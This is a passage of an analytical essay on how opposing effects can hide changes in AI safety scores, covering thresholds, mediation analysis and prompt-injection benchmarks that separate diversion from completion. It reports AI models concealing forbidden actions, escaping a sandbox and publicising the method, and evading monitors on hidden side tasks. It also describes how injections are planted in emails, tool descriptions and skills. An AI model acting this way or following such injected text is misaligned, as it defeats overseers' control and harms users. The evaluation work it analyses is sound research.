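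This is an inference from how thresholds work, not a finding about any developer. A thermostat corrects in both directions, but a safety threshold only pushes scores down, so a model that scores 0.05 can stay there. Scores will gather near the threshold only if something also pushes them up. The most likely upward pressure is the need to avoid over-refusal, since stricter safeguards block more harmless requests and annoy customers.

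Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives some evidence that safeguards respond to both pressures, rising capability and over-refusal. Fable 5.1 is the general-release version of a model that vetted users can get with looser safeguards as Mythos 5.1. Because the model's cyber capability had increased, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its filters, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. It also adjusted them to block fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5's filters did at launch. But a wider margin could also push the harm rate below its earlier level, which would not happen if the safeguards kept that rate at a fixed set point.

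Intermediate versions would be better evidence because they show a model before the corrections are complete. Anthropic's cards normally report only the final version, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected partners could use, also describes incidents with earlier internal versions. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, those versions took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal them. Anthropic changed the training at several points with such behaviour in mind and found no clear case of concealment in the final version.

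The account describes a loop of measurement and correction, which supports the first half of the inference. The second half remains open because the developer made the corrections in response to incidents, and nothing in the account indicates that it stopped at a fixed score.

To test the second half, outsiders would need these records for each release:

- the score of every candidate, including those that failed, with dates
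- the threshold, with evidence that the developer fixed it before testing
- the changes in safeguards between one candidate and the next
- the score of a helpful-only version
- the over-refusal rate.

If a threshold acts as a set point, new candidates should score above it at first, then score lower as the developer strengthens the safeguards. Scores should vary less among released models than among candidates, while the scores of helpful-only models keep rising. A developer that withheld every model that failed would also publish only acceptable scores, but it would have no record of adding safeguards between a failure and a release.

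A change of threshold would be another test. When Kennaway varied the reference as well as the disturbance, the controlled variable followed the reference almost exactly (a correlation of 0.998) and still had no detectable correlation with the disturbance. Released scores should likewise fall soon after a developer lowers its threshold, even if capability is rising.

The component measurements may not be precise enough to reproduce the released score. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the experimenter could measure 90% of the variance of the disturbance. The sum of the output and the measured disturbance had a correlation of only 0.132 with *P*, because the unmeasured 10% was much larger than the remaining variation in *P*. But the output and the measured disturbance still had a correlation of −0.947. Similarly, measurements of capability and safeguards could show that the two grew together,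 even if they were too rough to explain a one-point change in the score.

### Level scores without feedback

Some safeguards keep a score level without anyone correcting it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. Fable 5, the general-release version, performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its filters detect cyber requests and pass them to Opus 4.8 to answer.

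In Kennaway's terms, this is closer to a nail than to a thermostat. As long as the filters caught the same requests, Opus 4.8 would still answer them even if the underlying model became twice as skilled. Nobody would have to strengthen the safeguards to keep the score level. But if a safeguard failed, the full difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 would appear at once.

Large jumps in capability can also happen too quickly for the correction to offset them, as fast disturbances do in Kennaway's simulations. Something similar may have happened with Mythos Preview. Its capabilities increased so much that Anthropic decided against a general release and worked on safeguards for later models.

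### What the sensor misses

A controller can only control what it measures. In Kennaway's example, a candle warms a nearby room thermostat, which turns down the heating, so the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who didn't know about the thermostat might look for a way the furnace detects candles.

Ice near the thermostat would have the opposite effect and overheat the room. In a safety test, anything that lowers the measured harm rate without lowering harm in actual use acts like the ice. For example, the model may recognize that it is probably being tested. A developer who adjusts safeguards to keep the score at the threshold would then add too few, and could not detect the shortfall from the score.

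Anthropic describes such a gap between test and use. Before giving staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview, it ran a 24-hour alignment review and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic says the review missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in later monitored use. These incidents occurred in long sessions on networked computers, which the automated tests did not simulate well. The review missed the problem, and no changes cancelled out. But a developer who corrected a model only until it passed those tests would still have stopped too early.

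### Attackers who improve along with their targets

Attackers respond to results too. When a defence stops their usual methods, they look for others, and defenders then try to block those. An attack success rate that stays flat for several years may mean that both sides have improved a lot.

In a simple model, the chance *p* of a successful attack depends on the difference between the attacker's skill *a* and the target's resistance *t*:

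ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *t*

If skill and resistance increase by the same amount, *p* does not change. For example, if old attackers succeed against old targets 30% of the time, and skill and resistance both increase by 1.05 on this scale, new attackers will also succeed against new targets 30% of the time.

| | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker | 30% | 13% |
| New attacker | 55% | 30% |

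An evaluator who always tests the newest target with the newest attacker gets 30% both times. Testing the new target with the old attacker would show how much the defence has improved, and testing the old target with the new attacker would show how much the attack has. Evaluators could also record how long attackers of the same skill take to succeed, which is a useful measure even when they eventually do.

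The two sides want different success rates, so they don't act as a thermostat holding the rate at 30%. It stays there only while their improvements happen to match, and a sudden gain on either side will move it. A flat rate of this kind is therefore less useful for predicting future rates than a score that a developer is actively holding at a threshold.

The model itself can be the attacker, with the company's monitoring as its target. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that monitoring had improved since the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, but that Mythos Preview was also much more capable in software engineering and cybersecurity, and so better at getting around restrictions. In early tests, it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor flagging them. Mythos 5.1 was later among the most capable models Anthropic had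 tested at such tasks, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

Both sides have therefore improved, but this doesn't show how much the improvements offset each other. Measuring that would require the same crossed design, testing both the old and the new model against both the old and the new monitor.

### Users who respond to a safer system

People may also take more risk when something becomes safer, which is called *risk compensation*. For example, a driver with better brakes might drive faster and lose some of the benefit.

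Suppose an AI agent makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 actions and its user catches 90% of them, so one action in 10,000 does damage. A new version makes a serious mistake in only 1 of every 5,000 actions, but the user checks less as a result and catches only half, so one action in 10,000 still does damage. A test of the agent alone would correctly measure a fivefold improvement, while the rate of damage in the user's records would be unchanged.

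Full cancellation like this is a special case. It would be reliable if the user had a fixed level of damage in mind and checked less carefully until damage reached it, which would make the user a controller in Kennaway's sense. If the user still caught 80% of mistakes, damage would fall by 60%, from 1 action in 10,000 to 1 in 25,000. Damage would fall by 80% if the user checked as before, so the less careful user would keep three quarters of the benefit.

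Anthropic's account of its own staff fits the pattern. The company reports that they used Mythos Preview more broadly because it was more reliable than earlier models, often with more access and less frequent human involvement. But Anthropic doesn't say how far checking fell or how many more mistakes got through as a result. Staff may also have given the model more freedom because it was more capable, not because it seemed safer.

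An experiment could separate the two reasons. All participants would use the same agent, but a randomly chosen half would be told that it was a new, safer version. Any difference in how closely the two groups checked its work would come from the belief about safety alone.

### A better-aligned model with a higher risk

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be the best-aligned model it had released on essentially every measure it had, but also probably the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places.

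Anthropic gives three reasons why greater capability increases the risk:

- A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on bad intentions or misunderstands a request, especially if it is highly skilled in cybersecurity.
- It often uses complex tools in ways that are less intuitive to the average user, which makes casual oversight harder.
- It can work productively with more autonomy and more powerful access, so users have an incentive to watch it less closely.

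The comparison with the guide fits the third reason best. The experienced guide is safer on the same climb, and the extra danger comes from choosing more dangerous climbs. The first reason applies even if the tasks stay the same, since a rare mistake by a more capable model can do more damage.

Anthropic measured several of the components. Compared with Opus 4.6, deceptive behaviour fell by more than half, and so did the success rate of misuse attempts in adversarial tests. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities in real software, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.83. However, Anthropic judged the overall risk rather than calculating it from these figures. It assesses separately whether the model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed despite the safeguards. If attempts had halved, for instance, the expected harm would rise only if the average harm per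 attempt had more than doubled, but Anthropic does not estimate how much that average changed.

The incidents make its judgement plausible. In one test, a simulated user told an earlier version to escape from a secured computer and notify the researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Yet on every assessment that isolated propensity, all the versions Anthropic had used appeared to pose less risk than Opus 4.6. An evaluator with only those results would have concluded that the risk had gone down.

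Anthropic judged that greater capability outweighed better alignment, so its overall risk rating rose rather than staying flat, to "very low, but higher than for previous models". It added that a much more capable model with similar propensities would probably pose a still higher risk. It argued that developers have to speed up their progress on safeguards as capabilities grow, because maintaining existing safeguards is not enough to keep risk low.

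The headline label barely changed. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low. A reader who compared only the words "very low" would have missed the increase that Anthropic reported in April. The label hid this increase because the scale was coarse, not because the two effects had cancelled.

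In August, Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The September card for Mythos 5.1 kept the "low" label, which Anthropic attributed to increased uncertainty after those incidents. In its automated behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5. The higher label therefore reflects less confidence in the assessment and doesn't by itself mean that the newest model behaves worse.

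## Separating direct and indirect effects in statistics

Anthropic used judgement to weigh Mythos Preview's greater capability against its better alignment. With suitable data, researchers can estimate how much each of two opposing routes contributes to the overall effect. The usual method is *mediation analysis*, which divides the effect of a cause into an *indirect effect*, through a measured intermediate variable (the *mediator*), and a *direct effect*, through all other routes.

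### Suppressor variables and inconsistent mediation

In 1941 the psychologist Paul Horst described *suppressor variables*, which have no correlation with an outcome but still improve a prediction of it. Suppose a written test for trainee pilots measures mechanical skill and reading ability in equal parts, and the two are unrelated. If only mechanical skill matters for flying, reading ability doesn't predict flying ability by itself. But subtracting a reading score from the test score leaves only mechanical skill, which raises the correlation with flying ability from 0.71 to 1.

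Horst's suppressor doesn't have to cause anything, but later psychologists also used the word for a variable on an opposing causal route. Rucker, Preacher and colleagues (2011), in *Mediation Analysis in Social Psychology*, retell an example that Robert McFatter gave in 1979. In the usual version, more intelligent workers are better able to avoid errors on a dull task, but they also get more bored, and boredom leads to errors. If the two effects are equally large, intelligence and errors will be uncorrelated. Among equally bored workers, though, the more intelligent ones will make fewer errors.

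Statisticians call it *inconsistent mediation* when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000), in *Equivalence of the Mediation, Confounding and Suppression Effect*, point out that researchers measure mediation, confounding and suppression the same way, by how much the relation between cause and outcome changes when they add a third variable to the analysis. To tell mediation from confounding, researchers need an argument about what causes what.

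Zhao, Lynch and Chen (2010), in *Reconsidering Baron and Kenny*, call the same pattern *competitive mediation*, whether the effects cancel partly or completely. They use *complementary mediation* for effects in the same direction. One of their hypothetical examples of competitive mediation is risk compensation. Condoms protect against disease, but if they are easy to get, people may see less risk in having several partners, which spreads disease.

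### The linear decomposition

In the simplest model, the cause *X* changes the mediator *M*, and both change the outcome *Y*:

*M* = *aX* + ε₁

*Y* = *c*′*X* + *bM* + ε₂

As in the three-variable example of unfaithfulness, the total effect is

*c* = *c*′ + *ab*,

where *c*′ is the direct effect and *ab* the indirect one. (Zhao and colleagues swap the symbols *c* and *c*′.)

Suppose a developer trains 100 models and gives a random half of them a training update. The update raises capability by *a* = 0.5 standard deviations of a reference group of models, and each standard deviation of capability adds *b* = 0.20 to the harm rate. The update also includes refusal training, which directly lowers the harm rate by 0.10 (*c*′ = −0.10). The total effect on the harm rate is *c*′ + *ab* = −0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.

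Suppose also that capability varies by 0.5 standard deviations within each half, and that other influences vary the harm rate by 0.05. The table shows the results the developer's analysis would give on average. A regression estimates how much an outcome changes with each variable while the others in the regression stay fixed. An estimate more than about two standard errors from zero counts as statistically significant.

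| Regression | Variable | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate on update | Update | 0.00 | 0.022 |
| Capability on update | Update | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| Harm rate on update and capability | Update | −0.10 | 0.011 |
| Harm rate on update and capability | Capability | 0.20 | 0.010 |

The first regression suggests that the update had no effect. The other two give an indirect effect of 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.021, and a direct effect of −0.10, both far from zero.

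Knowing the components separately helps with forecasts. If the next update has the same refusal training but raises capability by a full standard deviation, the harm rate should rise by −0.10 + 0.20 = 0.10, which we could not predict from the earlier total of zero alone. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, makes a similar point about the contraceptive pill, whose direct effect reflects a stable biological relationship, while its total effect also depends on whatever affects women's chances of pregnancy.

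The −0.10 includes every route except measured capability, so it is not necessarily the effect of refusal training. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, advertising makes buyers more sensitive to price by leading them to consider more brands, but less sensitive by making brands seem more different. A study that measured only how many brands buyers considered would find an unexplained negative "direct" effect. Zhao and colleagues recommend using the sign of such an effect as a clue to the missing mediator. But a direct effect can also contain offsetting routes. Here, −0.10 could be the sum of −0.15 from refusal training and +0.05 from a looser filter.

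A noisy capability test would make both the direct and indirect effects look smaller. If half the variation in scores within each group were measurement error, the regression would give *b* = 0.10 and *c*′ = −0.05. The estimated total effect would still be zero, but each effect would appear half its true size.

### Total effects that are not significant

In 1986 Reuben Baron and David Kenny published a procedure that required a significant effect of *X* on *Y* before any claim of mediation. The requirement seems sensible, since without an effect there is apparently nothing to explain. For years, many psychologists would have stopped if the first regression showed no significant effect. Zhao and colleagues write that 12,688 journal articles had cited the procedure by September 2009, and that researchers abandoned promising projects and journals rejected good papers because the data failed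 its tests.

Zhao and colleagues replace the requirement with a single test of whether the indirect effect *ab* differs from zero. They prefer a *bootstrap* test, in which a computer draws many new samples from the data with replacement and recalculates *ab* for each. They then use the direct effect to classify the mediation as complementary, competitive or indirect-only.

Even when the direct and indirect effects have the same sign, one of them can be significant when the total effect is not, because the test of the total may be weaker. Rucker and colleagues simulated studies with *a* = *b* = 0.4 and a total effect of 0.2, drawing 5,000 samples for each sample size. Among the samples in which the total effect was not significant, the indirect effect was significant in 48% of those with 50 participants, 45% of those with 100, and 19% of those with 200.

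The direct and indirect effects in those simulations had the same sign, so they didn't cancel. The indirect effect was 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the direct effect was 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04. The indirect effect was easier to detect than the total effect because each of its links was fairly strong. With 50 participants, a test detects a correlation of 0.4 about 83% of the time, but one of 0.2 only about 28%. Measuring the mediator precisely widens the gap, as Rucker and colleagues note, because it makes *a* and *b* easier to estimate, but not *c*.

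A significant indirect effect with a non-significant total effect is weak evidence of offsetting. The direct effect must also be clearly different from zero and have the opposite sign to the indirect effect. *The complex relationship between the digital divide, social capital, and mental health among older adults* (2025) attributes a null total effect to opposing direct and indirect effects. But in its path model, the 95% confidence intervals for the direct effects of all four measures of the digital divide include zero, so these estimates don't establish an opposing direct effect, though one may exist.

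Rucker and colleagues still want researchers to report the total effect, and regard it as essential when a theory predicts one. The claim that an update makes a deployed model safer predicts a total effect, so a direct effect of −0.10 wouldn't support it if the total were zero.

### Controlled and natural effects

The formula *c* = *c*′ + *ab* holds only if the effects are linear and add up. More general definitions came from the epidemiologist James Robins. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) credits him with all three modern concepts of a direct effect. He described controlled direct effects in 1986. In 1992, he and Sander Greenland set out the ideas that Pearl later defined using causal graphs.

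Let *Y*(*x*, *m*) be the harm rate a model would have if an experimenter set the update to *x* (1 if applied, 0 if not) and capability to *m*. Let *M*(*x*) be the capability the model would have if the experimenter set the update to *x* but did not set capability. E is the average over all models.

- The **controlled direct effect** is the effect of the update if every model had the same capability *m*:
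  CDE(*m*) = E[*Y*(1, *m*) − *Y*(0, *m*)]
- The **natural direct effect** is the effect of the update if each model kept the capability it would have without the update:
  NDE = E[*Y*(1, *M*(0)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))]
- The **natural indirect effect** is the effect of giving each model the capability it would have with the update, but not the update itself:
  NIE = E[*Y*(0, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))]

The natural direct effect corresponds to the pill's effect through the chemical, and the natural indirect effect to its effect through pregnancy. Each value of *m* has its own controlled direct effect, but there is no controlled indirect effect, because fixing the mediator at any value does not block the direct route.

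Pearl uses the example of a drug that causes headaches to show how controlled and natural direct effects can differ. One patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for this patient only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient would take no aspirin without the drug, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. The controlled direct effect with aspirin is positive.

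A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin during treatment needs the drug's controlled direct effects with and without aspirin. A manufacturer who plans to remove the headaches the drug causes needs to know whether it would still work if patients took only as much aspirin as they would without the drug. The natural direct effect measures this.

In the safety example, the natural direct effect is the change in the harm rate that the update would have caused if it hadn't raised capability. The controlled direct effect at a high value of *m* is the change that the same refusal training would cause in a more capable model. Both are −0.10 in the linear model.

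### When the cause and the mediator interact

The distinction matters when the effect of the update depends on the level of capability. This happens whenever the harm rate is the compliance rate multiplied by the success rate, as it is for the two models that share a harm rate of 0.20. In that example, the cause is the change from the first model to its successor, and the mediator is the success rate. Compliance falls from 50% to 25%, and success rises from 40% to 80%.

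With the new compliance and the old success rate, the harm rate would be 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10, so the natural direct effect is −0.10. With the old compliance and the new success rate, it would be 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40, so the natural indirect effect is +0.20. The two effects add up to +0.10, although the total effect is zero.

As with the pill whose chemical did more harm in pregnancy, the two effects add up to the correct total only if we measure one of them from the other starting point. Once compliance has fallen, the same rise in success adds only 0.10, which cancels the natural direct effect.

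A regression has to include the product of the two variables to represent this. The correct equation here is

*Y* = 0.50*M* − 0.25*XM*,

where *M* is the success rate and *X* is 1 for the successor. The coefficient on *X* alone is zero, which a reader might take to mean that the change in compliance had no effect. But that coefficient gives the effect for a model that never succeeds, and such a model does no harm however often it complies. The controlled direct effect is −0.25*m*, or −0.10 at a success rate of 40% and −0.20 at 80%.

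Whether the components interact also depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale they add, because halving compliance contributes −0.69 and doubling success contributes +0.69. An evaluator who reports that refusals "removed 10 points of harm" should therefore state the success rate at which that is true, whereas "halved the harm rate" is true at every success rate in this example.

### The assumptions

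To estimate these effects from data, researchers have to assume that they have measured and adjusted for every common cause of

- the update and the harm rate
- the update and capability
- capability and the harm rate.

Choosing at random which models get the update ensures that the first two assumptions hold, but it doesn't help with the third, because the models' capability isn't assigned at random. The third assumption is the most likely to fail.

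Natural effects also require that no common cause of the mediator and the outcome is itself an effect of the original cause. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes this condition under the name *recanting witness*. Suppose the update makes a model reason for longer, and longer reasoning both raises capability and helps the model notice harmful requests. For the natural direct effect, reasoning would have to keep its old length where it affects capability but have its new length where it affects refusals. Data on the three variables and on reasoning length can't show what would happen then. Researchers can still estimate a controlled direct effect if they have measured reasoning length.

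### How a common cause can imitate offsetting

An unmeasured common cause can produce exactly the coefficients in the worked example when no harm-related effects exist at all. Suppose the capability score comes from a general coding test. The update adds practice in web design, which raises the score by 0.5 but has no bearing on harmful requests. The models also differ in how much security text their training data contained. Call this *U*:

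*M* = 0.5*X* + *U* + ε₁

*Y* = 0.40*U* + ε₂

Security text raises both the coding score and the harm rate, but neither the update nor the coding score affects the harm rate. Suppose *U* and ε₁ vary by the same amount. If the developer doesn't measure *U*, the regressions again give a total effect of 0, a capability coefficient of 0.20 and a direct effect of −0.10.

The false direct effect arises because the regression compares models with equal scores. An updated model got 0.5 of its score from web design, so *U* and ε₁ together must be 0.5 lower than in a model with the same score but no update. On average, *U* accounts for half of that difference, or 0.25, which lowers the harm rate by 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. The developer might attribute this reduction to refusal training, even though the update included none.

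The same thing may have happened in a genetic study, *CRP and SAA1 Haplotypes Are Associated with Both C-Reactive Protein and Serum Amyloid A Levels*. Variants of the gene SAA1 were associated with blood levels of the protein SAA, which were associated with levels of another protein, CRP. The total effects of the variants on CRP were between −0.006 and 0.054, and none was significant. The indirect effects through SAA were highly significant, and the direct effects were about as large but had the opposite sign. The study interprets this as suppression.

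But the body makes more of both proteins during inflammation, so inflammation could be a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. In that case the gene might have no effect on CRP by any route. The close match between the direct and indirect effects doesn't count against this explanation, because *c* = *c*′ + *ab* means the two estimates must be equal and opposite whenever the total is zero. The common-cause explanation also assumes less, since doctors already know that inflammation raises both proteins, whereas suppression requires two real effects that happen to cancel.

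### Setting the mediator

If the developer measured the amount of security text and added it to the regression, both false effects would disappear. But adjustment works only for common causes that someone thought of and measured well. An experiment that sets the mediator doesn't require identifying them. If the developer randomly chooses which models get extra training in a skill, no hidden factor can influence the choice. In the original example, each standard deviation of added capability would raise the harm rate by 0.20, while in the imitation, extra coding practice would raise the score without changing the harm rate.

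Randomizing both the update and the mediator is enough to estimate the controlled direct effects, as Pearl notes. However, the extra training must change only the capability in question. If coding practice also made a model more willing to comply, the experiment would mix the two routes again. An experiment with modest gains in skill may also be a poor guide to the effects of a much larger gain.

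Natural effects are harder to measure, even by experiment, because each person or model must have the mediator value it would have had under the other condition. Pearl cites Robins and Greenland as observing that this would require testing the same people both with and without treatment, which is rarely possible. This is easier with models than with patients, because a developer can copy a model and train one copy with the update and one without, which gives both *M*(0) and *M*(1) for the same starting model. To observe *Y*(1, *M*(0)), the developer would still have to build a version with the update's refusals and the old capability. That is easier when the safeguard is a separate part, as in two-by-two tests of models and safeguards.

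## Attack scores: whether a model complies and whether it succeeds

An attack on an AI agent has to get through several steps, and the attack success rate doesn't show at which step the failed attacks stopped. In an *indirect prompt injection*, for example, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read while working for its user, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds only if the agent meets the hostile text (*M*), the text diverts it from the user's task (*D*), and the agent then completes the attacker's task (*C*):

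P(success) = P(*M*) × P(*D* | *M*) × P(*C* | *M*, *D*)

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, calculated only from the cases that passed the earlier steps. The numbers below are invented.

| | Meets the text | Diverted after meeting it | Completes the attack after diversion | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 90% | 80% | 10% | 7.2% |
| Strong agent | 90% | 10% | 80% | 7.2% |

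The hostile text diverts the weak agent eight times as often as the strong one, but the weak agent usually fails to do what the attacker wants. An upgrade that gave it the strong agent's skill without changing its resistance would raise attack success from 7.2% to 57.6%. Lack of skill can also reduce how often an agent is diverted, because an agent that can't find the right file never reads the hostile text inside it.

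### Early evidence from prompt injection

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, which simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. They combined 97 user tasks with a set of attacker goals to make 629 test cases, and checked the final state of each simulation to see whether the agent had met the attacker's goal. They found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, which they explained by noting that weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection had worked.

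That explanation is plausible, but their three metrics don't test it directly. The metrics were success on user tasks without an attack, success on user tasks under attack, and how often the attacker's goal was met. None of these counts how often the hostile text diverted an agent that then failed at the attacker's task. The models were also from 2024, and even the best solved less than 66% of the user tasks without an attack.

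*INJECAGENT* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) removed some of the other reasons for failure. Each test started after the agent had retrieved the hostile text, which fixes the first factor at 1. About 30% of the generated attacker instructions lacked some detail the agent would need. The researchers added it, since failure on those instructions would not have shown resistance.

They ran all 1,054 cases twice, the second time with an extra prompt that told the agent to prioritize the attacker's instruction. The extra prompt raised the attack success rate for 19 of the 20 agents in their main results. The rate for GPT-4, prompted to use tools, rose from 23.6% to 47.0%. Claude 2 was the exception, and its rate fell from 11.4% to 3.4%.

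One possible reason is that the prompt had two opposing effects. It made the instruction more forceful, but it may also have made the attack easier to recognise. For data-stealing attacks, Zhan and colleagues recorded two steps separately, which narrows down where the change happened.

| Agent | Fetched the private data | Sent it to the attacker after fetching it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 32.7% → 61.0% | 97.7% → 98.2% |
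| Claude 2 | 26.5% → 5.4% | 58.1% → 50.0% |

The extra prompt mostly changed whether the agents started, and had little effect on whether they finished. This fits the idea that the prompt alerted Claude 2, but confirming it would require counting how often the model recognised an attack. The same count would be needed for a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to use tools, whose rate rose only from 6.6% to 7.1%. The prompt might have made the attack more forceful and the model more suspicious, so that the two effects cancelled out, or it might have had little effect of either kind.

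*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured diversion and completion separately, using working copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and of a Reddit-style forum. The attacker could do only what an ordinary user can, such as post a comment. The user's tasks were easy, while the 21 attacker goals included deleting a project and adding the attacker as an owner.

Agents began to follow the hostile instructions in 16–86% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0–17%. On average, the five models in the main summary were diverted in 49% of cases and completed the attack in 5%, so about one diversion in nine led to a completed attack. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence" and warn that more capable agents could be less secure if developers don't add proper safeguards.

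These agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An evaluator who saw only the 5% could have concluded that the agents resisted most attacks.

### Weak agents that "failed safely"

*When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) appears to show the same protection in a different setting. The researchers put hostile instructions into the descriptions that agents read to learn how a tool works. They tested eight models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 32 cases with five runs each. They judged whether an attack had succeeded by looking for its effects on an isolated computer, such as a new file or a record of data leaving the machine.

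GPT-4o carried out the attack in 99.7% of runs, and Qwen3 32B, one of the smaller models, in 72.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker models sometimes "failed safely" because they couldn't follow the several steps the attack required. For example, Qwen3 32B carried out only 15% of the attacks that involved running system commands.

Other results in the study make this doubtful. In the same command tests, Qwen3 32B completed 99% of the user's tasks, and in three other categories it carried out 96–98% of the attacks. A general lack of skill would probably have lowered those scores too. Some of the command tests check whether a model notices dangerous commands, so Qwen3 32B may have recognised the danger. Liu and colleagues did not measure diversion separately, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

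They also report that some models, mainly DeepSeek and Claude models, carried out the attack, noticed that the result conflicted with what the user wanted, and tried to undo the damage. A three-step chain leaves this behaviour out, so an evaluator who wants to know how much harm remains would have to measure recovery as a fourth step.

The robot-arm tests by Sun and Zhang are less open to dispute because no model refused in any of them, so every difference between the attack success rates comes from failed attempts. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate of any setting, 72%, compared with 80% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 91% for GPT-6 Sol. Astra's rate was lower because it failed more often, which could be mistaken for greater safety. At high effort, it completed every task in which the user openly asked for something harmful.

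On indirect injections, its results barely changed with effort. They were 91% at low, 82% at medium and 91% at high, a difference of one task out of 11. The scoring may partly explain this. Sun and Zhang counted an attack on the robot's settings as successful as soon as the agent saved the attacker's values, so these attacks required no skill in moving the arm.

### More capable agents are not always easier to attack

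Greater skill makes a model more likely to succeed at an attack once it complies, but doesn't determine whether it complies. In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) hid hostile instructions in *skills*, files of instructions that agents load for specialised work. When the instructions were plainly harmful, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models tested, carried them out in 8.5% of runs. The rate was 15.9% for Opus 4.5, the largest, and 46.3% for Sonnet 4.5, so it neither rose nor fell consistently with size across the three models.

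Schmotz and colleagues also tested instructions that could be legitimate or harmful, such as one to back up every document to an outside server. They ran each instruction with a policy that allowed the action, with a policy that forbade it, and with no policy. The averages below are for GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and Opus 4.5.

| Policy | Agent carried out the instruction |
|---|---|
| Allowed | 43.1% |
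| None | 46.8% |
| Forbidden | 26.1% |

Only the last row measures security failures, and on its own it overstates how often the agents respected the ban. They left the action undone 74% of the time when the policy banned it, but also 57% of the time when the policy allowed it. Only 17 of those 74 points reflect a response to the policy. The rest could come from general distrust of the instruction, failure to carry it out, or never having read that part of the file. An agent that ignored every skill would get the best possible score in the last row, 0%, even though it would be useless.

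Other researchers divide the outcomes by which defence stopped the attack. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) replaces the single success rate with four outcomes: refusal by the model, partial delivery, interception by the software around the model, and penetration of both. If the model changed and refused less, this could then show up as more interceptions, even if the penetration rate stayed the same.

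### Attacks that never reached the agent

All these comparisons assume that the attack was delivered and that the evaluator recognised success. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited an unnamed prompt-injection benchmark where neither could be relied on. Of its 43 attacks, 39 never delivered their hostile text, because the software recognised only four exact descriptions of where to insert it. The benchmark still counted all 43 as attack trials.

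The scoring rule had a separate fault. It recorded a success whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's own task required the same tool. A database query made for the user could therefore count as theft. Shaw re-scored 258 recorded attack runs with a rule that also checked what the agent had done with the tool. The attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%, although the recorded behaviour was the same.

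The most striking correction was for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model whose attack success rate fell from 62.8% on the old benchmark to zero out of 43 attacks on Shaw's repaired version. The repaired version was a new run with attacks that were actually delivered, so the fall reflects changes to the test as well as the scoring. The model encountered the hostile text in 41 of the 43 cases and never followed it. It also completed the user's part of the task in 72% of the attack cases, so incompetence doesn't explain the result.

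Zero successes in 43 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%. Shaw warns that the injections were subtle and did not adapt to the model, so a cruder or better-targeted attack might succeed. The result therefore removes the evidence that the model was highly vulnerable, but does not show that it is safe.

These were measurement errors, not offsetting changes in the model. But such errors can also push a score in opposite directions. Undelivered attacks tend to lower the success rate, while counting legitimate tool use as a successful attack tends to raise it, so a benchmark with both faults could produce a reasonable-looking score.

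Shaw checked for incapacity separately by requiring each model to complete ten trivial tasks with the tools before the security test. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten, so Shaw called its security "unmeasurable" rather than high. GPT-5.6 Terra passed all ten. With no added defence, only one of 43 attacks on it succeeded, and in 92% of cases it used the tools that its harmless tasks required. Its low attack success rate is much better evidence of resistance than the same rate would be for an agent that could barely use its tools.

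### Refusal and success on direct requests

When the user asks for harm directly, the model doesn't have to encounter hidden text first, so the only remaining steps are complying with the request and succeeding at it. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, and extended them to 440 with variations. In one task, the agent had to find a seller of fake passports and place an order. Each task required two to eight simulated tools.

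Each model has three reported figures. The refusal rate here includes tasks that the agent refused only after starting them. The *harm score* is the average score over all tasks, with partial credit for completing some of the steps on a checklist. The harm score among non-refusals is the same average without the refused tasks.

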